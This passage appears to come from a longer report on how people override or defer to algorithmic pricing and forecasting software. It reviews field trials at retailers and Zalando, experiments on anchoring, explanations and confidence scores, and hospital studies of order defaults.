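Zara's data don't show whether any particular override lost money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a car-parts retailer, though the decisions concerned stock rather than prices. The software selected parts to remove from particular stores, and the retailer's merchants, who manage what it sells, could keep them. For each part, the retailer followed the software in about 15 percent of the stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchant's decision in the rest.

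Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They raised it for products with growing sales and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The software has little sales history for a newly introduced part, so a merchant who knows which cars will soon need it may have an advantage. For older parts, the software has years of sales data to learn from.

In a later trial at a spare-parts chain, merchants changed the sales forecast used by the stocking software and let the software calculate the order. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with leaving the software alone. HSMAI's advice that hotels correct the forecast before changing the price is consistent with both trials' results. But the trials covered different decisions, and nobody randomly assigned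 merchants to one kind of override or the other.

In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues break down the results for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products that had earned the most gross profit produced about two-thirds of the total gain from the merchants' overrides, and the top fifth produced 97 percent. In three of the lower tenths, overrides lost a little money. Merchants overrode the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether those products earned a lot or a little. They could have accepted the forecasts for most of the low earners and given up almost none of the gain.

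The appendix also gives a condition for when a correction makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the software's forecast minus actual demand, and η the merchant's change to the forecast. If the changes average out to about zero, they reduce the variance of the forecast's errors only when

cov(ε, η) < −½ σ²_η

The left side is more negative when the merchant reliably lowers forecasts that are too high and raises those that are too low. The right side is half the variance of the changes, since every change can also introduce a new error. In the trial, the changes added 2,361 to the variance of the errors and removed 4,130, so the forecasts improved overall. Nearly all the improvement came from growing products, and the merchants made almost no difference for established ones.

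The same condition applies to prices if the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best price, as it does in the hotel model described earlier. Suppose every recommendation for 4C's floor plan misses the best rent by $20, half of them too high and half too low, and the property manager changes each one by $20. A change in the right direction gives the best rent, but a change in the wrong direction leaves the rent $40 away from it and makes the loss four times as large. She has to be right more than three times in four to reduce the average loss. If she changes each rent by only $10, she has to be right more than five times in eight. A manager who is right 70 percent of the time does better than chance, but her $20 changes would still cost the landlord money, while $10 changes would increase the landlord's earnings.

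### Salespeople who priced first

Another trial recorded what people would have charged before they saw a recommendation. For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals retailer whose 17 salespeople quoted prices to business customers. The software learned how each salesperson had priced in the past and recommended what that person would normally charge, rather than looking for the most profitable price. These recommendations can still improve on the salesperson's own pricing, because a salesperson might price the same order differently after a good or bad day.

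For eight business days, salespeople entered their own price for each quote and then received an email. In about 58 percent of the 2,075 quotes, chosen at random, the email also showed the software's price. The salesperson could accept that price, keep the original or edit it. Accepting and keeping each took one click, so the two had equal friction.

Gross profit per product line averaged $105.11 with a recommendation and $94.16 without one, a gain of about 11 percent. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profit on each one they accepted. Salespeople moved towards the software's price on only 19.5 percent of lines. When they couldn't see that price, they still moved towards it on 14 percent of lines because they reconsidered their own price. An analyst with a log of only the recommended and final prices would have wrongly attributed those changes to the software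 too.

The 11 percent figure may be too high. Customers accepted 52 percent of the lines whose price the salesperson left unchanged after seeing a recommendation, compared with 45 percent of the unchanged lines in the control group. An unchanged price gives the customer no new reason to buy. Seeing the recommendation may have led some salespeople to decide against a bad change, but part of the difference could be due to chance.

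On 44 lines, salespeople raised a price when the software recommended lowering it. Customers accepted 52 percent of these lines, slightly more than the average for all lines with a recommendation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer compare such quotes to the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken-leg" cases. A model may predict well whether someone will go to the movies tonight, but it fails if he broke his leg this morning and that fact isn't in its data. A salesperson who hears on the phone that an order is urgent also has information that the model lacks. Forty-four lines are too few to prove that salespeople were acting on such information.

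The researchers also simulated prices for 11,621 past quotes. Letting the software price all of them would have earned an estimated 4.9 percent more than the salespeople's prices. Having the software price 68 percent of them and people price the other 32 percent would have earned 7.8 percent more. People did better on orders with several products and on those with very high or low weights or costs. According to a Columbia Business School summary of the research, they also did better with new customers. The retailer never tried this split on real customers, and the researchers used the same model of demand to choose the split and to estimate its profit. That model had no data from the phone calls either, so it may have undervalued the salespeople.

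### Blocking overrides at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, machine-learning software sets the price unless a person overrides it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested what happened when the company blocked those overrides. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

The managers could only lower prices. They also chose a single discount for each product across all countries, while the software set a separate price in each country. Overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit.

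Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides using the software's own prediction of how the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with that at the algorithm's. They began with the half that ranked worst, covering 32,897 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days. The managers didn't know. In a larger trial, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked overrides for 13 days regardless of rank. These were the effects on products that managers had tried to discount:

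| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-ranked half, smaller trial | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All, larger trial | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Worst-ranked half, larger trial | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10%, not significant |
| Best-ranked half, larger trial | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

(Huelden and colleagues give the price increases as 30 and 14 percent, reading their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages. The table converts them.)

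The 237 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks because the researchers divided the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss the products would otherwise have made. Products that earned €137 instead of losing €100 would give the same figure. The gain from blocking the worst-ranked half was also far smaller in the larger trial and may have been zero.

The larger trial is the best evidence that a higher acceptance rate is not in itself a better result. When Zalando blocked every override, making the acceptance rate 100 percent, it made no more profit than when managers could intervene, and it made less when it blocked the better half of the overrides.

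Huelden and colleagues suggest why the software could distinguish good overrides from bad ones, even though managers were supposed to have information it lacked. Zalando limits how much the software can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can give. Managers can exceed those limits, and sometimes the software's own forecast supports doing so. If this explanation is right, some of the most profitable overrides corrected the limits rather than the forecast. A designer who sees many such overrides could loosen the limits for those products instead of relying on managers to exceed them.

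Both trials were short. Managers at Zalando sometimes discount a product because it is overstocked, and a two-week trial may miss the cost of clearing leftover stock at the end of the season. This could make blocking look more profitable than it is.

### Making useful overrides cheap

The trials suggest that people add the most value where the software has little data, such as for a new product or an unusual order. The merchants' results suggest that how much money the product earns also matters. A screen could put those cases at the top of the list and show what information the software lacks. For 4C, the property manager could tick a box for building work outside, choose the affected apartments and set an end date for the discount. That might take her thirty seconds instead of four minutes for a written explanation, and it would also give the vendor data on how much scaffolding lowers rents.

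Making overrides easier to enter could also make them more precise. Zalando's managers cover so many products and countries that a single discount across countries is the practical choice. If a jacket sells slowly in Germany but well in Spain, that discount needlessly gives up margin in Spain. A screen that filled in the countries where the jacket was selling slowly would let the manager correct the German price without changing the Spanish one.

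Friction may still be useful for routine changes. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it. People may save their large changes for when they have a good reason. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments because many organizations would forecast better with fewer of them. A little friction on each override would mostly discourage minor tinkering. But these studies examined forecasts rather than prices, and a rule that discourages small price changes would also discourage the cautious $10 corrections that a moderately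 informed manager can make safely.

Zalando's ranking suggests a way to avoid slowing every override equally. The software could accept a change immediately when its forecast supports it, and prompt for a reason only when it forecasts a large loss. If two of a property manager's six overrides raised a warning, she would spend eight minutes on forms instead of 24. But the warning should not block the change, because the software has no data on the scaffolding and could flag a sensible discount on 4C as a costly mistake.

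### When the seller's gain is the shopper's loss

All these trials measured success by what the seller earned. At Zara, most overrides were price cuts, so discounts would usually have been smaller if managers had followed the recommended prices more often. At Zalando, every override was a price cut, which saved buyers money even when it hurt the company's profit. When Zalando blocked the worst-ranked half of overrides in the smaller trial, profit rose, but prices rose by about a third and shoppers bought 65 percent fewer of the affected products.

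The seller's and the customer's interests don't always conflict. The metals retailer earned more because its customers accepted more quotes, and the recommendations seem to have worked mainly where the software suggested a lower price. An override can also hurt the customer, for example when a salesperson charges more because a buyer sounds desperate.

A trial at one seller also can't show what happens when its competitors adopt similar tools. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes a laboratory market in which participants set up their own pricing algorithms. Average prices rose when the experimenters supplied a default algorithm or nudged participants to avoid price wars. A vendor could truthfully tell each seller that such features raise revenue, even as customers across the market pay more. A trial of overrides in apartment pricing would have to track rents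 and vacancies at competing buildings as well as the landlord's revenue.

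## Experiments on displayed prices, explanations and confidence scores

The retail trials mostly varied whose price took effect. Laboratory and online experiments can vary what the screen shows while keeping everything else the same. Several asked people to price apartments or houses. These experiments can measure how far a recommended price moves people from the price they would have chosen alone, which a log of accepted and rejected prices doesn't record.

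### Estate agents and listing prices

Anchoring works even with numbers that carry no information. Russo and Shoemaker (1989) had people work out a date from their own telephone number and then guess the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. The telephone numbers strongly influenced the guesses.

In an experiment closer to pricing software, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it after seeing one of several listing prices. Both groups valued the house more highly when the listing price was higher, so the agents' experience did not make them immune. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later reported an anchoring index of 67 percent for professional agents. Such an index is usually the difference between two groups' average estimates, as a percentage of the difference between the anchors they saw. By that measure, if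 half the agents saw a rent of $1,800 for 4C and half saw $1,900, their average estimates would be $67 apart.

A recommended rent should carry more information than a listing price chosen for an experiment. If a manager thinks 4C's floor plan should rent for $1,790 and moves towards a recommended $1,836, she may simply be learning from a good forecast. Suppose that neither she nor the software is biased and that their errors are unrelated. The best weight to put on the software's price is then

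w = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_s)

where σ²_m is the variance of the manager's errors and σ²_s that of the software's. If she typically misses the best rent by $30 and the software misses it by $20, the best weight is 0.69, and she should settle on about $1,822.

This works only if the $1,790 is her own estimate. Suppose she sees the software's $1,836 first, and it pulls her estimate up to $1,813 without her noticing. If she then splits the difference with the software, she arrives at about $1,825, which gives the software's price three-quarters of the weight rather than the half she believes she gave it.

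### Moving the recommendation down the screen

A screen could show the manager last week's tours and applications before the recommended rent. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested a similar change in order. People saw a number either before or after some background information and then made an estimate. Their estimates ended up 51 percent of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68 percent of the way when it came after the background.

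If the facts about 4C supported a rent of $1,776 and the software recommended $1,836, those percentages would give estimates of about $1,805 and $1,795. Showing the recommendation later weakens its anchoring effect, but much of the effect remains. *First Impressions* (2026) found the same pattern with AI summaries of product reviews, which influenced shoppers' ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

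### New York apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the most detailed experiments on pricing with a model's help, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

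In the first experiment, four groups of participants also had help from a simple statistical model, and a fifth group had no model. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Half of the participants with a model could see its formula, and half saw only its price. On ordinary apartments every version gave the same price, so only the presentation differed.

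Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned each one's actual price. For twelve more, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. On ordinary apartments, they did better than people without a model but worse than the model alone. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only a price from the eight-fact model.

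The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large error. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People with a model gave higher estimates for it than people without one, probably because the model's price anchored them. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, even though the formula showed the $350,000 figure.

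Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the formula on catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before hearing of the model | None detected |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning on unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, none detected with it |

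The researchers think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them so many numbers to look at. People who understood the formula might also have guessed the model's inflated price accurately and then anchored on that guess, which stayed on the screen. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the formula still did harm when there was no warning, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

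The warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved people's estimates further from the model's price, whether or not they saw the formula. The researchers knew where to put the warning because they had invented the unusual apartments. Pricing software would have to find such cases itself, and managers might stop reading the warnings if most were false alarms.

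*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a house-price experiment, also found that people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI. However, participants chose when to follow the AI, and they may have relied on their own judgment for the houses that were hardest to price.

### Writing down a price first

In the third New York experiment, people recorded their own prices before they knew that a model existed, and showing the formula no longer did detectable harm. They may have looked at each apartment more carefully because they had to price it themselves. The evidence that pricing first helped is weaker than a direct test would provide, because nobody randomly assigned people to price before or after seeing the model, and the third experiment also had a shorter practice round.

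An own-price-first design makes it possible to measure the software's influence. Researchers call the measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

u₁ is the person's first price, m is the model's price and u₂ is the person's final price. If the manager enters $1,790, sees $1,836 and settles on $1,813, the weight is 0.5. RealPage's measure, the distance between the recommendation and the final rent, would be $23 whether or not the recommendation had influenced her.

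People who make their own estimate first still revise it substantially after seeing advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast and then revised it after seeing advice. The advice had an estimated weight of 0.65 in the revised forecasts when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to show that participants preferred the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether that would improve or worsen their answer, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

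It is unclear whether people defer more to software than to other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. But when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relabeled their model a "human expert", participants gave its prices about the same weight. A landlord therefore shouldn't assume that managers will resist a price more or less because it came from a pricing advisor rather than from software.

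Software can also prompt people to reconsider their prices without recommending one. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) had 643 people price apartments from the same New York data and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time, some saw a machine's price, and others looked again at pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. Seeing either the machine's price or the pairs made the revised estimates more accurate and more similar across people than reviewing them one at a time did. The machine's price had the larger effect. For 4C, the software could prompt the manager to reconsider whether a dark one-bedroom should cost more than a sunny one upstairs, without giving her a number to copy.

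Own-price-first designs may also become less effective with use. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price one apartment, see the model's price and go on to the next. Participants who saw the two-fact formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's prices, even before seeing those prices. They had apparently learned the formula and were applying it themselves. A manager who has seen a year of recommendations may do the same. She also knows yesterday's rent, which may itself be an earlier recommendation.

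### When reasons persuade too well

Vendors often promise to show the reasons for a recommendation, which should help a manager notice bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

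On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer with a confidence score reached 89 percent. Adding an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, gave 88 percent, not a significant difference. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, leaving little overall change. On book reviews, however, explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

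Recent experiments also provide little evidence that explanations work as a safeguard. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and finally its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect even on confidence, which averaged about 5.7 or 5.8 on a seven-point scale whether people saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. Neither experiment gives a landlord much reason to expect that adding an explanation beside each rent would improve decisions.

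### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score can direct a person's attention. Bansal and colleagues gave each group the same 50 beer or book reviews and split them at the AI's median confidence. This was how often the AI was right:

| AI's confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 24 | 1 |
| Lower half | 18 | 7 |

Someone with time to check only half the reviews could find seven of the eight mistakes by checking the half with lower confidence scores. A manager with thirty rents to approve could likewise use a reliable score to choose which ones to check.

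In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, while written explanations left their reliance largely unchanged. In the 2026 experiment with varied explanations, people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's confidence was higher.

That response does harm if the score is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's original scores poorly predicted how often it erred, so they corrected the scores before showing them to anyone. They could do this because every review had a right answer. A landlord never learns what a different rent would have earned, so "90 percent confident" beside a rent is almost impossible to check.

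A vendor could instead show the uncertainty in its forecast. Suppose the screen shows a forecast that a rent of $1,836 should bring between five and eleven applications this month, with 80 percent confidence. After a hundred such forecasts, the landlord can count how many came true, and if only 55 did, managers should trust the ranges less. This would test the forecast but not the choice of price, which also depends on whether the landlord cares more about revenue or occupancy.

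### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick acceptance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made a suggestion, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made others decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs produced similar results, so the table combines them:

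| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Repeated the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think stopped them from copying some of the AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also seems to have led them to reject some good advice. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent when the AI was right. On those rough figures, the forcing designs raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The tradeoff would be different for a landlord who could recover easily from small errors but not from a few large ones.

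More recent evidence is less favorable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a hint of this difference. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient, but people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement.

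Unlike the friction in RealPage's approval screen, forcing designs require effort before the user can either accept or override a price. But a 30-second wait for each of thirty rents adds 15 minutes to the morning. Waiting only on the five rents with the least certain forecasts would add two and a half minutes.

### Reasons that take seconds to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them can take as much work as doing the task, so people may sensibly skip the check and accept the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, where they saved people more work.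 They also reduced it more when they were easier to understand. In a separate study, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more.

The same reasoning fits a property manager. Suppose she checks a recommendation only if

q(g − c) > v

where q is the chance that it is wrong, v is the time the check takes, and g and c are again the value of a correction to her and the time a rejection takes. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a correction is worth 12 minutes of her time and a rejection takes four, she gains an average of 1.6 minutes from checking. She won't spend three minutes working through a demand curve, but she will spend 30 seconds on a sentence such as "twelve tours last week, no applications".

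If a rejection takes ten minutes, the average gain falls to 24 seconds, and even the short sentence isn't worth reading. A vendor that improves its explanations but leaves rejection slow may therefore see no improvement in managers' decisions.

A question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), supports giving concrete reasons. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased people's appropriate switching between their own answer and the AI's by 12 percent. For 4C, a similar explanation would give a fact the manager can verify, such as the tour count or the address of a cheaper apartment nearby, rather than a phrase like "strong demand".

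### A small amount of control

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus based on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

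In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76 percent chose it. The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
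| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles increased their use of it almost as much as letting them adjust by ten. People who could make these adjustments also forecast better on average, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than most people's own judgment. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones.

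An override button can therefore help a vendor win customers even if those customers seldom use it. It may also make them content with bad recommendations. If the software sets the rent for apartment 4C $100 too high and lets the manager lower it by only $20, she may feel that she has a say, but the renter still pays $80 too much. Even if a survey found that managers were satisfied with their control, they might still be unable to correct serious errors.

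Managers may rarely override the software because they agree with it, so a low override rate doesn't show that they are powerless either. Measures such as RealPage's 1 percent test also miss their small edits. A better check is whether overrides cluster where the software is most likely to be wrong, such as on a rent that rises for three weeks while nobody applies.

Adopting software and following it are also different decisions, as Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found in a laboratory market in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. In pairs, 300 people played competing sellers over five games. In one version, participants could let an algorithm set all their prices for a game, and they did so 53 percent of the time. In another, they could use the algorithm as an advisor whose price was already filled in, and they chose to use it 82 percent of the time. Adoption fell in both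 versions as people gained experience.

Participants who received the algorithm's advice often overrode it. The algorithm recommended either 4, the most profitable price if both sellers charged it, or 1, as a punishment after someone had undercut. Participants followed a recommendation of 4 between 50 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the game. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases, which delayed its return to recommending 4. By the last game, the market price averaged about 2.2 with the advisor and 3.1 in a version with no algorithm. Prefilling a price evidently doesn't stop people from changing it when overriding is easy and they see their profits after every round.

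### How far participants resemble property managers

Most of these participants were amateurs, but that may matter little for anchoring, since estate agents and pathology experts showed it too. Differences in pay are harder to dismiss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, with nothing extra for catching an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced over-reliance, so people with more at stake might have noticed the third bathroom. A property manager has a job to protect, but she may not share in the extra money from a better rent. If her boss dislikes overrides, she may even protect her job by accepting a price she doubts.

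Participants may also have been more attentive than managers usually are at work. Buçinca and colleagues dropped 49 of their 260 recruits, mostly for picking ingredients that weren't on the plate. Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 107 people who failed a reading check before their second study, and only 35 percent of the recruits for Bansal's law-school questions passed the screening and finished the task. Screening is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes people who click without reading, and a manager who has already approved many batches of rents may behave more like them than like the participants who remained.

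The experiments also gave people unusually good chances to learn. The New York participants learned the actual price of each practice apartment, and Bansal's participants found out after each review whether they were right. A manager has far more experience than someone who prices twelve apartments in one sitting, but she often can't learn from it whether she should have overridden the software. Nobody in these experiments had to explain a rejection to a supervisor.

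The results are therefore better for choosing which designs to test than for predicting how much a design will change rents. A landlord could run the test on its own approval screen for six months. Managers would enter a price before seeing the recommendation on a random half of the floor plans, and see it at once on the rest. A few floor plans, set aside before this split, would never show the recommendation. If managers' first prices drifted towards the recommendations over the six months, but prices on the floor plans set aside did not, managers would be learning to anticipate the software. Asking them for a price first would then no longer produce an independent opinion.

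## Defaults and required reasons in hospital software

Hospitals have tested prefilled choices, required reasons and locked orders on working doctors, sometimes in randomized trials. Doctors order drugs through software in much the way that property managers approve rents. The software fills in part of the order, and if something looks dangerous it may show an alert, a pop-up warning that the doctor has to deal with before continuing. Hospitals use four main devices:

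| Device | What the doctor sees | How the doctor gets past it | Nearest equivalent in pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order default | A drug version or number of tablets, already filled in | Change the entry | A recommended price, already filled in |
| Interruptive alert | A warning on top of the order | Close it | A warning about an unusual price |
| Alert that demands a reason | A warning with a menu or text box | Choose or type a reason | RealPage's "business commentary" |
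| Hard stop | A notice that the software won't process the order | Usually phone the pharmacy | A price that leasing agents can't change |

None of these works like auto-accept, because no prescription goes out until a doctor submits it. The hospital evidence on defaults therefore applies better to a price that waits on the screen for a manager's approval than to one that takes effect while she is on vacation.

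### A checkbox for brand-name drugs

In November 2014 the University of Pennsylvania's health system added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. When a doctor ordered a brand-name drug and left the box unchecked, the software prescribed the generic version if one existed. Mitesh Patel and colleagues evaluated the change in *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). Among drugs for ten common conditions, the generic share rose from 75 percent to over 98 percent, according to Medical Xpress' *Changing default prescription settings in EMRs increased rates of generic drugs* (2016).

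An earlier default for internal-medicine doctors had a much smaller effect, raising generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. When doctors searched for a brand name, the software listed only generic equivalents, and they had to click another tab to see the brands. Doctors could override either default with one click, so the effort of clicking can't explain the difference. A doctor who wanted a brand would notice that it was missing from the list, but one who typed a brand name out of habit could easily overlook an empty checkbox. The two tests also covered different groups of doctors, which may explain part of the difference.

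Doctors ticked the box when they thought it mattered, including for 22 percent of prescriptions for Synthroid, a thyroid drug that Medical Xpress describes as having different hormone levels from its generic version. A one-click opt-out lets the hospital see this kind of disagreement. If every tick had required a paragraph and a phone call, the figure might have been far lower, and the hospital would have lost a sign that doctors considered this drug an exception.

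The generic rate was still high two and a half years later, according to Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates*. Patel and colleagues compared prescribing before and after the change, so something else could have caused the jump. One hospital ruled out that kind of explanation by switching its default back. Orders for platelet counts after blood transfusions rose from 7 percent of patients to 59.4 percent when the hospital made the count the default, then fell to 7.5 percent when it undid the change. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, the systematic review that describes this example, reports that all nine changes of default shifted what doctors ordered, though three of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

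### Ten tablets or twenty

The number of tablets in a prescription is more like a rent than the choice between two versions of a drug is, because the doctor can move part of the way towards the default. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, studied two emergency departments in Philadelphia. In the old software, doctors had to type in the number of opioid tablets. The new software listed 10 tablets first and 20 second, and doctors could choose another quantity with a further click or by editing the order.

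The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets, the default, rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, but the average number of tablets didn't change because doctors switched to the default from both larger and smaller quantities. The share for 11 to 19 tablets fell by 13.3 percentage points, and the share for fewer than 10 fell by 5 points. Delgado and colleagues suggest that hospitals should initially set the default to the lowest quantity doctors already prescribe.

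A prefilled rent could have the same effect. Suppose that one manager would charge $1,810 for a one-bedroom without a recommendation and another would charge $1,862, but both accept the software's recommendation of $1,836. The $52 difference between their rents disappears while the average stays the same, so someone looking only at average rents would miss the software's effect.

The best evidence on quantities comes from the Bronx. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments either to keep their existing defaults, typically 30 tablets or a blank, or to switch to 10. The trial covered 21,331 patients. This was the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer:

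| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a default of 10 | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Kept existing defaults | 28.4% | 36.0% |

In a before-and-after comparison, the new default would appear to have added 15.8 percentage points, but doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids anyway. The default added 7.6 points and removed about two tablets per prescription, after adjustment for that trend and other differences. Patients at the sites with the lower default were not significantly more likely to need another prescription within 30 days. Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the effect of pricing software, as when a vendor reports how revenue changed after a landlord switched on its software in a rising market.

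Montoy and colleagues varied the default quantity shown to doctors at two emergency departments, using 5, 10 or 15 tablets or a blank in random order. Each additional tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription, Physician's Weekly reported. That is about 19 percent on the anchoring index described earlier, well below what researchers have found for estate agents. This may be because the doctors were choosing a quantity they prescribed routinely, while the agents were valuing an unfamiliar house.

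Removing a default doesn't always remove its influence. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that the average opioid prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4 after a Memphis hospital removed its 20-tablet default in 2018. Senior surgeons cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but surgical residents, who are still in training, hardly changed theirs, although they treated similar patients. Lord and colleagues think the old default may have shaped the residents' habits. The study had no control group, and it took place while concern about opioids was growing. Still, a property manager who learned to price apartments from on-screen recommendations might likewise keep charging similar rents after the recommendations disappeared.

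### Surgeons who didn't notice

In October 2020 a surgical service at the University of Michigan cut its default opioid prescription after tonsil operations from 30 doses to 12 without telling anyone. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, then interviewed 16 of the surgeons. None had noticed the change, though ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription. Several of those ten believed the change hadn't affected them.

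The surgeons' remarks fit two of the usual explanations for defaults. One resident took the number as advice from Epic, the hospital's record software, saying, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Another said that residents were hurrying between operations and weren't going to override things. A senior surgeon thought defaults guided residents but not him. Kao-Ping Chua had led the change and conducted the interviews, so the surgeons may have been polite about whether it was a good idea, but they had less reason to say falsely that they hadn't noticed it.

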